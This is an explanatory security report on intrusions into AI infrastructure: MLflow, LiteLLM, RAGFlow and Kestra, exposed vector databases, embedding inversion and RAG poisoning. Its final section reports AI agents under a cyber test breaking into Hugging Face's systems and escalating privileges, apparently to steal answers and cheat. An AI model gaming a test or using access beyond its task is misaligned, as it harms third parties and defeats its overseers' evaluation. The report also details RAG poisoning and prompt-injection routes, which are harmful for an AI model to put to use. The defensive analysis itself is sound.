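Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw by checking the address of every connection as soon as MLflow opens it, including connections that follow a redirect. Researchers then found four ways around the new check using IPv6 addresses with an older IPv4 address embedded in them. The developers closed these gaps in version 3.16.0 in September.

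### When a login helps

Rapid7 (2026) reports that the flaw first appeared in version 3.3.0 and that, if the owner has turned on MLflow's built-in login, an attacker needs valid credentials to use the test function. The login is off by default, so this requirement protects only owners who have turned it on. Many news reports instead say that anyone can exploit the flaw in every version before 3.15.0.

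The login also had weaknesses. MLflow's settings file came with a default administrator password until version 3.16.1, released on 17 September, according to Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026). Turning on the login without changing that password added little protection. In versions before 3.10.0, a separate flaw let people use some of MLflow's functions without logging in. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* reports attacks on that flaw since 20 July 2026, five months after the developers fixed it.

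### From the first report to the federal deadline

The advisory credits two people who found the flaw independently. The official record, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), gives the publication date and includes an entry by CISA. The security company watchTowr, which runs honeypots around the world, was the first to report attacks. Paganini (2026) quotes watchTowr's announcement in *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*. SOCRadar's *MLflow* reproduces the details of CISA's listing.

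| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | A researcher reports the flaw privately to MLflow's developers | Endor Labs |
| 26 June | A second finder reports it publicly | Endor Labs |
| 17 August, 21:16 UTC | The CVE record becomes public | MITRE |
| Within hours | Attackers scan the internet for MLflow servers and attack honeypots in the cloud | Paganini |
| 19 August | CISA adds the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities | MITRE |
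| 2 September | Deadline for US federal agencies to deal with it | SOCRadar |

The date of the fix is less certain. A social media post quoted by SOCRadar puts the release of version 3.15.0 six weeks before the advisory, which would be early July, counting back from 17 August. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) dates the disclosure to 2 August, but the second finder's report had been public since June.

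Owners therefore probably had several weeks to install the fix before the first known attacks. Many had little reason to hurry, since the CVE record was not public until 17 August. The first attacks that watchTowr reported came after the record appeared, 52 days after the public report. Earlier attacks may have occurred without reaching its honeypots.

CISA gave agencies two weeks for the MLflow flaw, but had allowed only three days for the Ray flaw it listed on 17 August. It rates the MLflow flaw's technical impact as "partial", meaning an attacker does not gain full control of the affected software. This is correct for the tracker itself, but the credentials attackers get through it may be much more useful to them than control of the tracker.

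### Evidence of stolen credentials

In its announcement, watchTowr said attackers were "exfiltrating cloud credentials and secrets", but the evidence it described came from its honeypots. Its threat specialist Yordan Ganchev later told Cyber Daily that attackers were targeting MLflow servers in the cloud "in an attempt to extract credentials". These statements are good evidence that attackers knew how to use the flaw and wanted credentials, but they don't establish that any company lost them.

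CISA's listing suggests there were real targets, because the agency adds a flaw only when it has evidence of exploitation, but it doesn't publish that evidence. Rescana's *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft* describes victims in technology, finance, healthcare, research and government. It doesn't name them, so the claim is hard to check.

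The number of servers at risk is also unknown. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* mentions more than 60 million downloads a month, but one company's automated systems may download the same package many times. Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode warned in Cyber Daily against estimating exposure from that figure.

In the attacks watchTowr recorded, the attackers used the tracker as their entry point and were after the credentials. There is no public account of what they did, or would have done, with the credentials.

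### Two trackers with the same flaw

Suppose the bank runs two MLflow servers in Amazon's cloud, both on a vulnerable version and without a login. The fraud team's server has a workload identity that can read and write files only in the bucket where the team keeps its models. The marketing team's server has an identity that can read every bucket in the bank's account and start new machines. Perhaps someone wanted the server to launch training jobs and chose broad permissions to save time. An attacker steals the credentials of both identities.

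| | Fraud team's tracker | Marketing team's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Stored models | The attacker can copy, alter or delete the models in one bucket | The attacker can copy the models in every bucket but can't alter them |
| Customer records | Safe, unless the team keeps some in the same bucket | The attacker can copy all records stored in buckets |
| Passwords in backups and settings files | Only those in the one bucket | Those in any bucket |
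| Computing power | No loss | The attacker can run machines at the bank's expense |
| What remains when the credentials expire | Any altered files | Any machines the attacker has started |

A compromise of the marketing tracker would harm the bank far more in most respects. The attacker could copy every customer's payment records, even if marketing had never used them. A new machine could mine cryptocurrency or, if the stolen identity is allowed to connect it to the bank's cloud network, give the attacker a foothold there. That foothold would remain after the credentials expired and MLflow was updated. The attacker could attach a more powerful role to the machine only if the stolen identity passed Amazon's PassRole check.

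The fraud team's tracker has much narrower permissions, but it can write to the bucket. An attacker could use that permission to add a command to a pickle file, as IBM's testers did, and wait for the production server to load it. The attacker could then reach the system that scores the bank's payments. An attacker can't use the marketing identity this way because it can only read the buckets.

The bank can store the models as safetensors and compare each file's fingerprint with the approved one before deployment. It can't simply remove the fraud tracker's write permission, because by default an MLflow tracker stores the files itself.

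The flaw scores 9.3 on both servers because the score doesn't reflect the permissions of each server's identity. If the bank can update only one server today, it should probably update marketing's, but it can know this only if someone has recorded those permissions.

Updating MLflow does not cancel credentials that an attacker has already copied. Blake (2026), in *MLflow CVE-2026-64849*, advises owners to find out which credentials the server could have exposed, how long they remained valid and whether anyone used them. Blake also cautions that an exposed credential does not prove a further intrusion.

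### Trackers hidden from the internet

Removing a tracker from the internet protects it from the scanning that watchTowr saw. But notebooks, training machines and often data scientists' laptops must still connect to it to record their runs, and an intruder who controls one of them can use the same connection. If the tracker has no login, the intruder can go straight from a phished employee's laptop to the tracker's cloud identity, even if that employee has no cloud account.

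In such an intrusion, the attacker would enter through the laptop and use the tracker to reach other systems. The route would be much shorter than the one IBM's testers took to MLflow.

The intruder could also use the tracker to get around segmentation. Suppose the bank lets its servers open a database's administration page but blocks office computers from it. An intruder on an office laptop couldn't open the page directly, but could have the tracker fetch it and then read the result. Blake says outsiders can likewise use the flaw to reach services that the company thought were available only from inside.

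Even from inside the network, the redirect method requires the tracker to contact a website with a public address. If the bank allowed its tracker to contact only a few approved sites, the intruder would have to find one that could be made to redirect the tracker. Such egress control would make the attack harder, even though the stolen credentials return to the intruder through the internal connection. The advisory also describes a method in which the attacker changes the address behind a website's name between MLflow's check and its connection, but it describes the redirect as the reliable method.

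No public report appears to describe an intruder using this flaw from inside a company's network. That is weak evidence that nobody has done so, because honeypots on the internet can't detect such attacks. For a report to exist, a company would have to find the intrusion in its own records and choose to disclose it.

### Why session-based metadata services should have helped

Amazon added the second version of its metadata service, which requires a session token, to counter flaws of this kind. An attacker can't meet that requirement through the MLflow flaw. After the redirect, MLflow sends a plain request to read a page, which is the wrong type for obtaining a token, and the attacker can't add one to it. The other redirect, which preserves the original message, also produces the wrong type of request.

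A machine that accepts only the second version should therefore have kept its credentials safe, even with a vulnerable MLflow server on it. This follows from how the two systems work, but no published results from the attacks confirm it. watchTowr hasn't said publicly which version its honeypots used or whether any attempts failed because of it.

The protection works only if the owner has turned off the first version. Amazon also lets a machine accept both versions, and the first still answers requests that have no token.

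The second version protects only the credentials the metadata service provides. An attacker could still use the flaw to read other internal pages, and some trackers keep cloud keys elsewhere. Rapid7 describes a separate flaw, CVE-2026-4035, that could make MLflow versions before 3.11.0 send the contents of their environment variables to an attacker's server. Those variables sometimes include the keys to the artifact store. Unlike the metadata service's credentials, these keys may be permanent, so a thief could use them until someone replaces them.

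## Three AI systems Microsoft found compromised: LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra

The public record of the MLflow attacks ends at the theft of credentials from honeypots. Microsoft has described what intruders did after breaking into three other AI systems. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), published on 26 August, reports the company's investigations of a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow document-search system and a Kestra workflow server.

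All three systems were exposed to the internet, and each intruder got in through one of them. The intruders wanted passwords and keys, and two also mined cryptocurrency. Only the LiteLLM intruder is known to have used stolen credentials to log in to a second system. Microsoft worked from records of the programs that ran on each machine and the connections those programs made. It doesn't name the systems' owners or date the intrusions.

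### From the LiteLLM gateway to its database

LiteLLM holds a company's provider keys and also lets the company switch between providers without rewriting its applications, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder probably got in through the gateway itself. On how, it says only that the evidence is consistent with a combination of two flaws. The first is the one in LiteLLM's connection test, which CISA listed as exploited in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.7 and notes that an attacker must be logged in to use it. The second flaw, in a web library called Starlette, can remove that requirement in some set-ups, so even a gateway with a strong administrator key could have been vulnerable.

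The intruder first searched the environment variables of the gateway's main process for provider keys, the gateway's master key, the login for its administration page and the connection string for its database. A connection string tells a program where a database is and usually includes a user name and password. The intruder's program had three ways of sending out what it found, in case one failed because the machine lacked a necessary tool or a firewall blocked it.

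The intruder could use the connection string to log in to the gateway's PostgreSQL database. The database ran as a separate service in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so this was lateral movement, and it required no further flaw. A short program took the connection string from the gateway's environment, installed PostgreSQL client software if it was missing, logged in and copied records from at least two tables. It then sent the records out in small pieces.

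One of these tables contains all the virtual keys the gateway has issued, according to LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB*. The other contains model configurations, which can include provider keys, but only if the owner has chosen to store models in the database. Microsoft says the stolen records "could include" provider keys, so it may not have seen their contents.

The database holds encrypted provider keys, but the intruder had already searched the gateway's environment, which contains the secret for decrypting them. LiteLLM uses the master key as that secret unless the owner sets a separate one, and the intruder was looking for the master key. The search terms that Microsoft lists might have missed a separate secret, but the intruder still controlled the gateway and could have gone back for it. Although Microsoft doesn't report that anyone decrypted the keys, an owner in this position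 would have to assume that the intruder could.

As with the marimo notebook and its database, segmentation could hardly have prevented this step. Microsoft recommends limiting the permissions of the gateway's database account, but LiteLLM has to read both tables to work. At the bank, the same login might also give access to the log of staff questions to the chatbot. Microsoft doesn't mention that log among the tables the intruder copied.

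The intruder also used the gateway's machine to mine cryptocurrency. They disguised their malware as a system service and deleted the scheduled tasks of rival miners. They added their own SSH key to one of the machine's accounts, which could have let them return after the owner updated LiteLLM.

### Other routes to a gateway's keys

Another flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in the part of LiteLLM that checks users' keys, let attackers access the database without running code on the gateway. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reported that attackers began exploiting it in late April 2026, within days of its disclosure. Encryption should have been more useful in those attacks, because someone who copied the database this way would have had the encrypted provider keys but not the secret in the gateway's environment.

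A gateway's access to models can also come from its workload identity. On 12 June 2026, the security company Darktrace noticed a machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy" mining cryptocurrency in Amazon's cloud. The machine's identity had access to Amazon Bedrock, a service for using AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026). After an intrusion like this, the owner would have to investigate how that identity was used, as well as replace the keys in LiteLLM's settings.

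LiteLLM's own developers suffered an intrusion in October 2026 because they had not cancelled a leaked key. On 27 May, they had accidentally published the master key for their Agent Platform, a separate tool for running AI agents. They soon noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but did not cancel it. On 10 October, an intruder used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave the intruder the owner's access to every repository.

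The intruder used this access to steal two engineers' tokens. On 21 October, the intruder altered the release process, started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Approval normally requires an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the developers had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to release updates more often.

The result was a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and let the attacker run code, according to LiteLLM (2026). It was available for about an hour and three quarters on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, and for longer as a ready-made container. The attacker entered through the Agent Platform and went through GitHub to reach the target, the release process. A company that promptly installed the new version on its gateway could have lost the same kinds of keys as the owner in Microsoft's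 investigation, even if it had never exposed the gateway to the internet.

### RAGFlow and the keys users had yet to enter

The bank could use RAGFlow to build its staff chatbot, which answers questions from internal documents. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. RAGFlow also stores the language models' settings, including the provider keys that users enter.

Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder probably entered through RAGFlow, but low confidence about which flaw, if any, they used. Several published flaws would fit, though some require a login, which the intruder might have obtained through another weakness. All the relevant code runs inside one RAGFlow process, so Microsoft could not tell from its records which part the intruder had exploited.

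Several days before the intruder ran any code, the RAGFlow server fetched a web address that an outsider had given it. The address belonged to a service that records which servers contact it. Security testers and attackers both use such services to look for SSRF flaws. A company that noticed this unusual connection would have had days to respond, far longer than the intruders in Sysdig's records allowed.

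Once inside RAGFlow's container, the intruder's scripts located the application's files and added a hidden one. They then changed a file that RAGFlow loads at startup so that it would also load the hidden file. The hidden code attached itself to the function that saves a user's model settings. When someone entered a provider key, the code sent the attacker the key, along with the provider's name, the model and its address, and then let RAGFlow save the settings as usual. If sending failed, the code suppressed the error. Users would have noticed nothing, and administrators would have found no separate program in the list of running processes.

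Suppose the bank learned that its OpenAI key had leaked. An employee would cancel the old key, create a new one and enter it in RAGFlow's settings. Replacing a stolen key is normally the right response, but the hidden code would send the new key to the attacker too.

It is safe to enter new keys only after the owner has cleaned the system and fixed the flaw that let the intruder in. Restarting RAGFlow doesn't help if the altered files are still there, because the hidden code loads again. Building a new container from a trusted copy of the software removes changes made inside the old one, unless the altered files are in storage that both containers use. Fixing the flaw is difficult in this case because Microsoft couldn't identify it. The keys from before the intrusion need replacing too, since an intruder who could change RAGFlow's code could probably also read its stored settings.

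Microsoft doesn't say how many keys the attacker obtained, or whether anyone entered a key after the infection. In one place it writes that every key entered from then on went to the attacker, and in another that the code "could capture" them. It found no cryptocurrency miner or reverse shell, and it doesn't report the attacker moving from RAGFlow to another system, so RAGFlow was both the entry point and the target.

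### Kestra and the secrets of other containers

Kestra runs workflows, which are sequences of automated tasks. A company can use it to collect new data every night, retrain a model and start the updated version. To do this, Kestra has to run programs and log in to other systems.

Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder probably used CVE-2026-49869, a flaw in Kestra's login check. It let anyone who could connect to the server create and run a workflow without logging in. The workflow's commands ran as root inside the container of the worker (the part of Kestra that carries out tasks), according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-49869* (2026). OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-49869* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and a publication date of 26 June 2026. Kestra versions 1.0.45 and 1.3.21 fixed it.

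The intruder's workflow opened a shell, where they could run operating-system commands. They found that the container had access to Docker, the program that manages the machine's containers. Containers normally can't read each other's settings, but Docker has the settings for all of them because it starts each container with its environment variables, including any passwords and keys. The intruder used Docker to read the settings of the other running containers, as an administrator could.

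This did not require another flaw, because Kestra can build and start containers as part of a workflow. Kestra says its worker needs access to Docker for these tasks, by default through a connection on the same machine. Kestra's *Docker CLI* warns that whoever uses this connection has all of Docker's permissions. Datadog's *Containers should not mount the Docker socket docker.sock inside them* says that access to Docker from inside a container can allow "full control of the host".

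A Kestra server whose workflows build containers needs access to Docker, unlike the Langflow server in the JADEPUFFER case. But Kestra can use Docker on a separate machine. If that machine runs only Kestra's tasks, an intruder can't use the connection to read other programs' secrets. At the bank, for example, the experiment tracker, which holds a key to the artifact store, should not run on a machine whose containers Kestra can manage.

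The Kestra intruder soon installed a miner for the cryptocurrency Monero and renamed it to avoid detection. A later workflow downloaded a script that collected data and saved the results in Kestra's storage for workflow data. This left fewer suspicious files on the machine. It may have let the intruder retrieve the results through Kestra's normal interface, in which case egress control would not have stopped the data from leaving. Microsoft doesn't say which secrets the intruder found or whether they used any to log in elsewhere.

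### The three cases compared

| | LiteLLM | RAGFlow | Kestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable way in | The gateway (high confidence); the evidence fits two known flaws | The application (high confidence); the exact flaw is uncertain (low confidence) | A flaw in the login check (high confidence) |
| Credentials within reach | Provider keys, master key, virtual keys and the database login | Provider keys entered after the break-in | Secrets in the environment variables of other containers |
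| Onward movement | Login to the PostgreSQL database | None reported | Access to Docker and other containers' settings; no reported login to another system |
| Use of the access | Stealing keys, mining and keeping a way back in | Stealing keys continuously | Collecting data and mining |

Microsoft concludes that the intruders consistently aimed to collect credentials, keep their access and make money from the computing power. The last aim does not fit RAGFlow, where Microsoft found no mining. An owner could have noticed the intruders on LiteLLM and Kestra from high processor use, but the theft from RAGFlow used almost no computing power.

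Microsoft doesn't attribute the three intrusions to one group, although it lists an internet address that scanned several of the AI systems. Some of the intruders' programs were unusually tidy and full of comments, which can be a sign of AI-generated code, but Microsoft declines to draw a conclusion from this.

None of the three accounts describes the theft of a model. This is weak evidence that models are safe from such intruders, because LiteLLM and RAGFlow mostly pass requests to models that run elsewhere and would not normally hold a company's own weights. Kestra might have offered a route to the weights if it ran the bank's training pipeline, because the secrets of a neighbouring container could then include the login for the model registry. Microsoft doesn't say what the Kestra server was for.

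Three selected cases also can't show how often intruders compromise such systems. Microsoft doesn't say how many investigations it chose from, and it sells Defender, a security product it recommends for detecting these attacks. Microsoft's detailed records suggest that all three machines were running monitoring software. Owners without such software might never have discovered the intrusion, particularly in RAGFlow's case, so published investigations probably miss many of the less noticeable thefts.

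## Vector databases

The intruder on the RAGFlow server that Microsoft investigated was after provider keys, but a document-search system also gives access to the text of the documents it searches, which is usually stored in a vector database. There appears to be no public account of an intruder reaching a company's vector database from a foothold elsewhere in the company, so the evidence comes from internet scans, published flaws and laboratory experiments.

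### What the database contains

Before a chatbot can search a document, the application splits it into passages, often a few paragraphs long. It sends each passage to an embedding model, which returns a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The application stores this list in the database, usually with the passage itself and metadata such as the file name, date and department.

When someone asks a question, the application turns it into an embedding with the same model used for the stored text, so that the database can find the closest passages. Some applications keep the passages elsewhere and store only references to them in the database, but storing the passages and embeddings together is simpler.

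Suppose the bank loads three documents into its staff chatbot. The embeddings in this example have only two numbers each.

| Document | Who may open the original | Passage in the database | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday policy | all staff | "Staff receive 28 days of leave a year." | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Board paper | directors | "The Leeds and York branches will close in March." | (0.1, 0.9) |
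| Disciplinary letter | personnel department | "The York branch manager received a final warning." | (0.5, 0.6) |

A cashier asks which branches are closing, and the question's embedding is (0.2, 0.9). A common way to compare two embeddings is to multiply the corresponding numbers and add the results. The board paper scores 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83, the disciplinary letter 0.64 and the holiday policy 0.27. Without further checks, the chatbot would answer from the board paper and tell the cashier about the closures.

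A careful developer prevents this by recording in the metadata who may read each passage and having the application search only the passages the cashier is allowed to see. But an intruder who connects to the database directly can leave out the application's filter and request all three passages without asking a question. The bank's file server would record nothing unusual, because nobody has opened the original documents.

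### Logins are often optional

The four products below are open-source databases that a company can run on its own machines.

| Database | Default when a company runs it itself | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chroma | No built-in login; accepts connections on all of the machine's network interfaces | Put a separate login system in front |
| Qdrant | No login; accepts connections on all network interfaces | Set an API key and restrict the network connection |
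| Weaviate | Anonymous users can query the database | Turn on API keys or a company login, and turn off anonymous access |
| Milvus | Login turned off | Turn it on and change the administrator's password |

According to Chroma's list of changes, version 1.0.0, released on 1 March 2025, removed built-in authentication. Older guides still describe the login settings, but Chroma now tells users to treat them as historical. Someone who follows such a guide may believe they have set a password when they haven't. The Chroma Cookbook, a collection of advice for users, recommends putting a proxy that checks logins in front of versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.10.

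Qdrant's *Security & Access Control* warns that all self-hosted installations are insecure by default, while those in Qdrant's own cloud require a key. Owners can create a read-only key, which prevents tampering but still lets its holder read every collection (a named group of passages and their embeddings). Finer keys can limit the holder to particular collections, but they would not protect the board paper if the bank kept all three documents in one collection. Whoever creates a finer key must also specify its rights, because a key created without them gives full control.

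Before version 1.20.0, a Qdrant database running on several machines didn't check the key on requests sent over the internal connection between them unless the owner turned the check on. A firewall would usually have kept outsiders from reaching that connection, but an intruder inside the company's network might have reached it.

Weaviate's *Security Checklist* tells owners to disable anonymous queries. One user turned off every login method, including anonymous access, but the database still accepted unauthenticated requests. According to a reply in the Weaviate forum thread *Anonymous Auth disabled, but still allowing unauthenticated requests (k8s weaviate deployment)*, the software treated this configuration as if no setting had been chosen and allowed anonymous access. The user had to turn on another login method before the ban took effect. Weaviate's *Authentication* strongly discourages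 anonymous access except for development and evaluation, and the company's cloud service comes with logins already set up.

Milvus creates an administrator account called root with the same published password on every installation, according to Milvus' *Authenticate User Access*. Requiring a login therefore adds very little protection if the owner keeps that password.

UpGuard, a security company that looks for exposed data, points out that the developers of Elasticsearch, an older search database, also once left authentication to the application. They changed their minds after frequent data leaks.

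### Flaws that defeat the login

Even owners who turned on Milvus's login were exposed to CVE-2025-64513, published on 10 November 2025. An intruder could skip the login by adding a suitable header, a piece of information sent along with a request. This gave them full administrator rights, so they could read, change or delete everything. Wiz's *CVE-2025-64513* rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Milvus's developers fixed it in versions 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025) adds that owners who can't update immediately can remove the header from requests before they reach Milvus. The assessment in GCVE's record lists no known exploitation.

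In May 2026, HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, published a flaw in Chroma that gives an intruder control of the server as well as the data. The flaw affects Chroma's older Python server but not its newer one, written in Rust. A user who creates a collection can name an embedding model on Hugging Face for the server to download. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) explains that the server loaded the model before checking the user's login. Python code included with the model could therefore run before the server rejected the request.

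The intruder could then read the server's environment variables, keys and stored data. At the bank, those keys might include one for the embedding model or the original document store, so the intruder could move from the database to those systems.

Tonglet reports trying to contact Chroma four times between February and April 2026 without getting a reply. According to SecurityWeek, another researcher says they reported the flaw in November 2025. The security company Hadrian says version 1.5.9 still contained it. HiddenLayer advised using the Rust server or letting only trusted machines connect to the Python one. Blocking the server's access to Hugging Face should also stop the attack HiddenLayer demonstrated, but the server could then not download legitimate models from there.

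The number of Chroma servers on the internet that are vulnerable to the flaw is unknown. SecurityWeek reported that it affected about 73% of them, but HiddenLayer's figure is the share running version 1.0.0 or later. Many of those servers probably use the Rust program, which Chroma's ready-made containers have included since that version.

A separate flaw, CVE-2026-45832, affects companies that divide one Chroma database between teams or customers. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*, a logged-in user could bypass the division through an older set of commands in the Python version. If the bank relied on that division to keep board papers apart from the staff handbook, someone with a login meant for the handbook might have been able to read both.

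### Chroma servers on the internet

UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 Chroma databases on the internet in April 2025 and queried each one for its collections and their contents. Of these, 406 (35%) returned some data without a login. The rest returned a login error or were empty, so some of them may not have required a login either.

Most of the 406 servers contained only simple experiments. Others seemed to supply data to real chatbots, such as descriptions of hotels and rental flats in India, most of which a business would share with customers anyway. One server, apparently belonging to a company that helps online shops appear in search results, held records of customer support chats. The owner had probably added them so that the chatbot could use earlier answers, but customers may type anything into a support chat, including private details.

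The most notable database contained personal information about people in a programme for contributors to Canva, an online design service. It belonged to My Jedai, a very small Russian company that lets customers build their own chatbots. People's data can therefore end up in the vector database of a company they have never heard of. According to UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us*, UpGuard told My Jedai about the exposure on 1 May 2025, and the company had secured the database by the next day.

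In July 2025, Trend Micro (2025), another security company, counted more than 200 Chroma servers with no authentication. Its later study, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, found 2,500 exposed Chroma servers between September and mid-December 2025, but doesn't give the number that held readable data. That total is more than twice UpGuard's, although it covers over three months and may include servers that were online only briefly. The most common version was 0.6.3, from January 2025, which suggests that many owners install Chroma once and never update it.

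Trend Micro had a language model on an isolated computer sort a sample of the documents by subject. The ten most common categories included personnel records, prices and other financial data, and information that could identify people. Nobody checked the results, because the researchers deleted each document straight after the model read it. They advise taking the findings "with a large pinch of salt". The model also invented categories of its own. The study is reasonable evidence that some exposed databases hold sensitive text, but it can't show how much.

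### Recovering text from embeddings

An intruder can sometimes recover text from its embeddings, a technique called embedding inversion. Storing only embeddings in the database and keeping the passages somewhere safer therefore protects them less than one might expect.

The best-known early result comes from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding. Their program then computed the embedding of each guess, compared it with the target and corrected the guess, over many rounds. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts, which are one or two sentences long, exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

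To recover text from embeddings this way, an attacker had to know which embedding model the victim used, run it on their own guesses, and train an inversion model on many examples from it. Exact recovery was much rarer for longer passages, and passages in a real database often run to hundreds of tokens. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings made recovery much harder while barely affecting search.

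*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an inversion method that doesn't require training a new inversion model for each embedding model. Its results are rougher than those of earlier methods, recovering the main meaning of a text rather than its exact words. The attacker must still be able to use the embedding model.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed that requirement too. They converted embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one without any of the original texts. For some pairs of models, an existing inversion method could then extract information from as many as 80% of the documents. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 92%, because it counts every document the method revealed something about, and the recovered text was imperfect. The conversion requires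 a large collection of embeddings, which an intruder who copies a whole database may well have.

The bank's sentence about the branch closures is short enough for the 2023 inversion method. An intruder on the chatbot's server would probably have access to the right embedding model, since the chatbot uses it for every question. But that server can normally fetch the passages themselves, so the intruder would have no reason to invert their embeddings. Inversion matters more when someone steals only the database or a backup of it. The bank should protect such a backup as it would the documents.

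### Planting false documents

An intruder who can write to the database can change what the chatbot tells people without modifying the language model. UpGuard demonstrated this on its own Chroma database by adding misleading documents, deleting correct ones and replacing others with text that sent users to an address an attacker controlled. UpGuard didn't measure how often the chatbot repeated the false information.

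Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested in *PoisonedRAG* how often planted passages make a language model give a false answer. They chose questions and a false answer to each, then added five malicious passages per question to databases with millions of genuine ones. The first part of each passage resembled the question, or in the simplest version repeated it, so that the search would find the passage. The second part supported the false answer. The model gave the false answer about 90% of the time.

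The number of genuine passages hardly mattered because, in the main experiments, the application gave the language model only the five closest passages, and the malicious ones could take all five places. When the application retrieved more than five, genuine passages got through and the attack succeeded less often. The attackers also had to know roughly what people would ask. The language models tested are now old, so the success rate may differ for current ones, but a newer model still can't use a correct passage that the search didn't return.

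The researchers assumed that the attacker could only add passages. An intruder with full write access could also delete the correct ones, which should make the attack easier. The intruder could also read the existing passages first and copy their style.

A false answer could also help an intruder move further into the company. If employees ask the bank's chatbot how to reset a password, a planted passage could send them to a fake login page. They would have more reason to trust that link than one in a phishing email, because it would come from the bank's own system.

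If the bank noticed the damage, it could delete the database and rebuild it from the original documents, provided the intruder hadn't altered those too. The chatbot only needs to read the database to answer questions, so the bank could give it a read-only key and let only the program that loads documents add passages. An intruder on the chatbot's server could then steal text but couldn't add any.

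### How much evidence there is of real intrusions

The scans found hundreds of Chroma databases that strangers could have read, but don't show who, if anyone, did. Stealing data this way would not involve lateral movement. Wiz included a Chroma decoy in its honeypot study but describes no attack on it.

The closest thing to evidence of tampering comes from Trend Micro's study, in which a language model classed a few dozen of the sampled documents as prompt injection, meaning text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Trend Micro thinks intruders may have planted these documents, or the databases may have belonged to a malicious application. The model may also have misclassified harmless documents, such as articles about prompt injection.

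The attackers who moved between systems had targets other than vector databases. Those who entered through marimo copied PostgreSQL and Redis databases, and Microsoft doesn't report any theft of documents in the RAGFlow intrusion it described. JADEPUFFER's encryption program looks for files that hold embedding indexes, but nobody has reported it encrypting one.

An intruder could reach a vector database using known techniques. The chatbot's server must be able to connect to the database and, if there is a login, must hold the key, just as the marimo notebook held the login for PostgreSQL. Thefts of this kind may have gone unnoticed. Qdrant, for example, keeps an audit log (a record of who made which requests) only if the owner turns it on, and by default it deletes the daily files after about a week.

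## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the largest public store of machine-learning models and datasets. In July 2026, an intruder entered its internal systems through a program that processes users' datasets. Over one weekend, the intruder gained administrator rights on several Kubernetes clusters and access to some of the company's own code. Few companies have described an intrusion in as much detail as Hugging Face, which recovered records of about 17,600 of the intruder's actions and named the mistakes in its own settings that had helped the intruder.

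The intruders were OpenAI models whose cybersecurity skills the company was testing, mainly an internal research model but also GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran as AI agents, roughly 700 of them according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Hugging Face believes they expected to find the test's solutions on its site and were trying to steal them to cheat. The dataset-processing program was therefore the entry point, the clusters were waypoints and the datasets with the solutions were the target.

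Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Nearly everything known about the agents' route inside the company comes from these two documents and from other people's analyses of them.

### From an uploaded dataset to control of a machine

Users upload too many datasets for anyone to check by hand. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) counted 187 million files in the public datasets. Hugging Face therefore processes datasets automatically, with programs called workers that run in Pods on a Kubernetes cluster. Each dataset can include a settings file that specifies where the worker should find the data, so someone who uploads a dataset can give instructions to a program inside the company's production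 systems.

The agents first attempted server-side request forgery (SSRF) with settings files that pointed to web addresses, including the address of the metadata service. This failed because the worker fetched data only from approved addresses. The agents then pointed the worker to files on its own disk. The address restriction didn't cover local files, so the worker read them and returned their contents.

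The agents had not yet run any code, but they already had the worker's environment variables. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells access-management software, says these contained Amazon keys and the password to an internal database. The agents also obtained the worker's source code, which showed how it handled settings files. They then used a second flaw, in which the worker treated part of a settings file as a template and ran the Python code they had put there, giving them a foothold in the Pod.

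At 10:10 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the agents read the Pod's service account token, which let them send requests to the cluster's control plane. They got the credentials of the node, the machine running the Pod, from the metadata service. The node's identity had more rights than the Pod's and let the agents log in to the control plane as the node.

The agents next used Kubernetes' normal token-issuing function to request tokens from the control plane for the storage driver, a program that connects disks to Pods. The tokens were valid for 24 hours. The agents then checked the permissions of the storage driver's account and found that it could create Pods anywhere in the cluster.

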